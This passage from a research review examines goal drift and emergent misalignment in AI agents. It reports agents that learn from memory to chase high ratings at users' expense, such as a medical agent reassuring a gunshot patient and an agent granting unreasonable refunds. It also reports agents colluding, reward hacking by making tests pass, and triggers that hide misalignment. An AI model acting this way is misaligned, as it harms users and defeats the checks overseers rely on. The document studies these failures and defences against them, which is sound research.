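The fund experiments also count any departure from the instruction as a fault, which isn't always reasonable. Menon and colleagues ran a smaller test, with five seeds, in a simulated emergency room where the agent was told to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages and patient deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. An agent that gave in would be scored as drifting from its instruction, though it might be acting on values its developers had trained into it. Most models resisted the pressure here too, and they recovered from GPT-4o mini's record more easily than in the fund experiments.

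Developers have since replaced all the models in these two studies with more capable ones, so the scores may not describe current agents. Longer tasks also produce other kinds of failure. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a simulated vending-machine business that can run for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of confused behaviour, from which it rarely recovered. An average score would hide these breakdowns, which had no clear link to how full the context was. They look more like a loss of competence than a change of goal.

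The survey also notes that agents on long tasks often compress their context into a summary, which can silently erase instructions. An agent can't follow a rule that is missing from the summary, however stable its weights are.

Some designers use a second agent to watch for drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a steering agent to detect and correct drift during the task. It argues that drift is hard to catch because it builds up from actions that each look plausible, and that much work may already be wasted by the time of a check at the end.

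### Agents that rewrite their own memory

An agent with frozen weights can still carry experience from one task to the next by saving notes. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) studies agents that revise their own model, memory, tools or workflow after each task. The rule for these revisions usually rewards better performance without requiring the agent to keep its original safety behaviour. The paper calls the resulting harmful changes "misevolution".

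In one experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of programming problems three times and summarised the strategies that had helped. In another, a program spent 20 rounds improving the workflow of a different coding agent. Shao and colleagues then gave both agents harmful programming requests and counted refusals:

| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Refusals with an added warning |
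|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Warning the first agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, did not restore its original refusal rate, and neither did warning the second to pay attention to safety when combining answers. The first agent's attacks succeeded in 20.6% of cases after the change, up from 0.6%. In about a quarter of cases, it neither refused nor produced working harmful code, so the fall in refusals overstates the rise in actual harm.

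The new workflow wrote three answers and combined them, favoring the more detailed ones. For a malicious program, the most detailed answer was often the most dangerous. The agent became less safe without a new goal, through a seemingly harmless tactic that worked well on ordinary problems.

An agent can also learn from its memory to pursue good ratings at the user's expense. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which past feedback favoured a shortcut. In one, a medical agent had earned high ratings by reassuring people, so it advised a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Across seven models, agents took the harmful shortcut in 71.8% of cases on average, compared with none when the memory was empty. The warning about memories reduced this to 51.4%. Because the researchers wrote the memories, these figures don't show how often such shortcuts would arise in practice.

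In another experiment, a customer-service agent built its own memory over 100 rounds. Its behaviour on ten test questions stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to associate refunds with good ratings. This was a single case with few test questions, but the mechanism is plausible. One new memory can change many later decisions, so writing to memory less often wouldn't make the changes gradual.

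These agents had frozen weights, so no goal in the weights changed, and deleting the memory would probably remove the refund habit. But users interact with the whole agent, including its memory, and its effective priorities did change.

When eight models created a tool for a harmless task and reused it where security mattered, they acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. This mostly measures whether they noticed security flaws, so it provides little evidence about their goals. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also studies both memory and tools, and warns that an agent may keep reusing a faulty early tool as it collects more tools.

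### Habits and tipping points

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alignment Tipping Process* that experience can override training once rule-breaking starts to be rewarded. In their first experiment, agents solved maths problems either directly, for a penalty of 0.2, or with a coding tool, for a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer earned a reward of 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore improves the expected score only if it raises the chance of success by more than about 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or 10 on a hard one.

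The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use the tool, by two common methods called DPO and GRPO. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers, while GRPO rewards the better of several attempts. Over five rounds, each agent accumulated a record of easy problems in its context, and the researchers tested it on hard ones:

| Model | Tool use at start | Tool use after five rounds | Accuracy at start | Accuracy after five rounds |
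|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| With DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| With GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

The agents became worse at earning the reward, although Han and colleagues describe the change as a shift towards self-interest. On each hard problem, the GRPO agent gained about 0.20 in reward by using the tool less and lost about 0.70 through wrong answers. Using the tool less had worked on easy problems, and the agent applied the same habit to hard ones. The experiment is better evidence that recent experience can displace trained tactics than that it can change a goal.

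The second experiment comes closer to a tipping point. Eight agents each decided whether to collude. In one version, each colluder's capital grew by 20% if at least four agents colluded and shrank by 20% otherwise, while the other agents' capital stayed the same. In this version, training against collusion cut the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO, but the rate rose again over three rounds as agents saw collusion succeed.

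A simple calculation shows why training could delay collusion without stopping it. With these payoffs, an agent gains on average by colluding if it has a better than even chance of finding enough partners. If the others decide independently, the break-even rate depends on the threshold:

| Colluders needed | Collusion pays if each other agent colludes with probability above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9% |
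| 4 | 36% |
| 6 | 64% |
| 8 | 91% |

GRPO brought the rate very close to the break-even point for a threshold of four, so a few lucky early successes could start a cascade of collusion. With thresholds of six or eight, agents tried less often after failed attempts, and collusion often fell to nearly zero. The same model therefore moved towards or away from its trained behaviour depending on the payoffs. Trained behaviour was more stable in a bargaining game, where DPO agents kept to their assigned side through six rounds while untrained agents increasingly abandoned theirs.

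### One set of weights for skills and values

Developers could avoid these problems by clearing an agent's memory and training lasting lessons into its weights, but a model has no separate weights for goals and tactics. The same weights produce its programming skill, its politeness and its tendency to deceive.

Suppose a skill and a disposition depend equally strongly on the weights, and the directions that increase them have a cosine of 0.5. Training that raises the skill by 1 unit also raises the disposition by 0.5 units. Halving the learning rate halves both changes per step, but the model needs twice as many steps to learn the skill, so the disposition still rises by 0.5 units. Lowering the learning rate doesn't slow the disposition relative to the skill, because the same update changes both.

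The best-known evidence that skills and values interact in this way is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

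The effect seems to depend on what the training examples imply about the kind of assistant that would write them. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in the original experiment after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when users requested it for teaching.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that general misalignment requires smaller changes to the weights than misalignment confined to one topic, and is a more stable solution. This could explain why a narrow lesson spreads so widely, since training would then reach the general version first.

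In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow task to test whether a model could learn it without becoming less aligned elsewhere. They found no strong run that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. Training also shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated questions. Of the studies in this report, this one most directly tests whether slower learning protects a model's values, though it covers only one task and the schedules they tried.

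### How general is emergent misalignment?

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the training topic. Their score divides the increase in bad behaviour by the largest increase possible. If a model deceives in 60% of cases before training and 77% afterwards, the score is 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43. Five of the eight models show the range:

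| Model | Average score | Score for deception | Change in ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Training on harmless answers to the same prompts had almost no effect, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the change. The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least on average, but Gemma became much more deceptive. Qwen3.8 may have hardly changed because the fine-tuning method covered only part of its unusual architecture. Ministral's high score may be partly due to lost ability, since a less capable model also gives bad answers.

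The usual test, which gives a single score for eight open-ended questions, would miss much of the change in models' behaviour. After training on insecure code, the models scored an average of zero on those questions, even though discrimination rose by an average of 0.18. Among pairs of trained models with identical scores on the usual test, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

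Realignment may be as fragile as misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), training a misaligned model on a few good examples seemed to realign it, but most of the apparent effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad examples. When the lengths were equalised, the model could switch back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour as the training data changed, so it had no stable disposition in either direction.

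Emergent misalignment is better evidence of a change in values than the fund experiments are, because nobody tells the model to behave badly. But most tests for it score a model's answers to separate questions, so they show that its dispositions changed, not that it now pursues a consistent aim.

Checking the training data is not always enough to keep a model's goals from changing. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated lists of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned.

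### Reward hacking and hidden misalignment

Models can also learn bad tactics without a misaligned dataset. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning this tactic in a realistic training process made a model misaligned more broadly.

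According to a summary by Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic's safety training on chat-like prompts brought misalignment on similar prompts to zero, but up to 70% of the original effect remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. Inoculation prompting worked better, reducing misalignment by 75% to 90%. The training prompt states that reward hacking is allowed, so hacking no longer implies a willingness to break rules. Anthropic has begun to use this method in training its Claude models.

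Inoculation lets the model learn the tactic but weakens the link between the tactic and the model's values, because it changes what the tactic implies about those values. Slowing down training would not weaken this link.

Dubiński and colleagues then tested how well such remedies work when a prompt resembles the training data. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when they told it to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was 25%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate under the same instruction was still 22.3%.

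Training on good examples afterwards worked better and removed most of the problem. After 10,000 examples, the rate under the Python instruction was only 0.41%, though this was still about ten times the rate without the instruction.

After inoculation, the inoculation prompt can still trigger the unwanted behavior. In one experiment, the training data contained 90 questions in a distinctive format, with answers that matched Hitler's biography. The inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without inoculation, the trained model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used the distinctive format. With inoculation, it did so close to 100% of the time when the inoculation prompt was present and almost never when it was absent. Some inoculated models also identified themselves as Hitler when a prompt told them never to adopt an unexpected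 character.

Anthropic uses inoculation on models that learn from their own answers and reason before responding, and both differences probably help. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong answers, the inoculation prompt triggered misalignment in 11.6% of cases, compared with 21.6% when the answers came from another model. For a different model, the rate was 3.1% when the training data included written reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without it.

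The remaining misalignment is hard to find without knowing what triggers it, much like an adaptive controller's drift during a quiet period.

### Slow decline during self-training

Weights can also change when a model generates its own practice problems and trains on its solutions. Shao and colleagues ran 200 steps of such training on two versions of Qwen2.5-7B and tested their safety every ten steps. Both gradually became less safe, whereas the customer-service agent changed suddenly. The training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Later safety training on one model raised its rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

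The gradual decline left time to notice and stop it, but nothing in the training pulled the model back.

### Anchoring a model to its earlier self

The standard anchor is a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model as it was before training. Training then minimises

task loss + λ × D(model, reference),

where λ is the strength of the anchor and D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the two models' predictions differ. The reference stays frozen.

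Like other anchors, the penalty resists good changes as well as bad ones. If a model's rate of harmful answers rises from 1% to 20%, the divergence for that choice is

0.2 ln(0.2/0.01) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.99) ≈ 0.43.

If the model instead starts to use bullet points in 20% of its answers, up from 1%, the penalty is the same.

Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences and found that the KL penalty effectively prevented emergent misalignment but hindered learning on an artificial arithmetic task that required very different behaviour from the original model's. They also cite an earlier finding that misalignment can return after a little further training without the penalty. The penalty therefore has to stay in place as long as the model keeps learning.

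Steering the model's internal activity towards an "evil" direction during training was also an effective defence. This is meant to remove the pressure on the weights to shift in that direction, but it could stop the model from learning at all when it was trained with rewards. Randomly chosen examples of good behaviour did not hinder learning, but they only partly prevented misalignment and made some answers less coherent.

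The best overall method chose the good examples more carefully. It scored each one by

(loss of misaligned models − loss of aligned model) / loss of aligned model,

leaving out a small constant that prevents extreme scores. An answer with a loss of 2 for the aligned model and 3 for the misaligned ones scores 0.5. A high score means that the answer is natural for an aligned model and unlikely from a misaligned one. The method then removed refusals, because too many of them made the model refuse or ramble in reply to ordinary questions.

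These examples expose errors that training can correct, much as informative inputs do for an adaptive controller, so the method is more selective than a KL penalty. But Dubiński and colleagues warn that mixing in good data can hide misalignment from standard tests, and choosing the data well doesn't rule this out.

Another approach restricts the directions in which the weights may move. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the main direction of the weight updates changed much more in training runs that led to reward hacking than in clean ones. They therefore removed any part of an update that lay outside the directions seen in a clean run. On mathematical problems, this delayed reward hacking and better preserved performance. The delay is useful if developers plan to stop training soon,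 but it doesn't make the model's goals stable. Unlike projection in an adaptive controller, this method limits the direction in which the weights move but not how far they move in total.

### Networks with fast and slow parts

Anchors use a single set of weights and a fixed reference. Another option is to give a network several sets of weights that change at different speeds. Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, adapted a model of how connections between brain cells become more permanent, called synaptic consolidation. One can picture it as a row of connected beakers. Learning changes the water level in the first and smallest beaker, and water flows between neighbours until their levels match. For two beakers with levels u₁ and u₂,

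C₁ du₁/dt = learning + g(u₂ − u₁)

C₂ du₂/dt = g(u₁ − u₂)

where C₁ and C₂ are the sizes of the beakers and g is the width of the tube between them. Suppose C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 99. If a brief disturbance raises the first level by 1, the water spreads out and both levels end only 0.01 higher. But if learning holds the first level at 1 and g is 0.1, the second rises by 0.63 after 990 steps. The slow part ignores brief disturbances and follows lasting ones.

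In the full model, the last beaker also leaks, which pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their original values. The method also depends on ordinary gradient steps, because optimisers such as Adam rescale each update and so remove the difference in speeds.

Chua and colleagues applied this to successor features, which predict what an agent will encounter if it follows its policy. Multiplying these predictions by a set of reward weights gives the value of each action. The agents learned to walk in simulated bodies whose mass kept changing, or to find a coloured box in slippery rooms. Methods that protected earlier learning did better than methods that reset part of the network to help it learn afresh. Slowing the successor features also worked better than slowing the action values directly.

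The experimenters concluded that when the world changes gradually, instability limits learning more than inflexibility does. This supports using slow components to preserve skills, but it is weaker evidence about goals, because they set the rewards themselves. The agent also learned its reward weights, the part most like a goal, without consolidation, while the slow parts of the network held predictions about the world.

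*ε-WM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts how a robot will move, using frozen networks and two states that adapt at different speeds. The fast state corrects a wrong prediction at once, and the correction then shrinks by 20% per step, so about half of it is gone after three steps. The slow state accumulates errors that persist, such as those caused by a heavy load. In simulation, the model's prediction errors were 16% to 34% lower than those of the best alternative.

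The fast and slow states both reset to zero before each new stretch of observations, so errors can't build up across stretches. A language-model agent that cleared its notes before every task would avoid the refund habit in the same way, but it would also lose everything useful it had learned about its customers.
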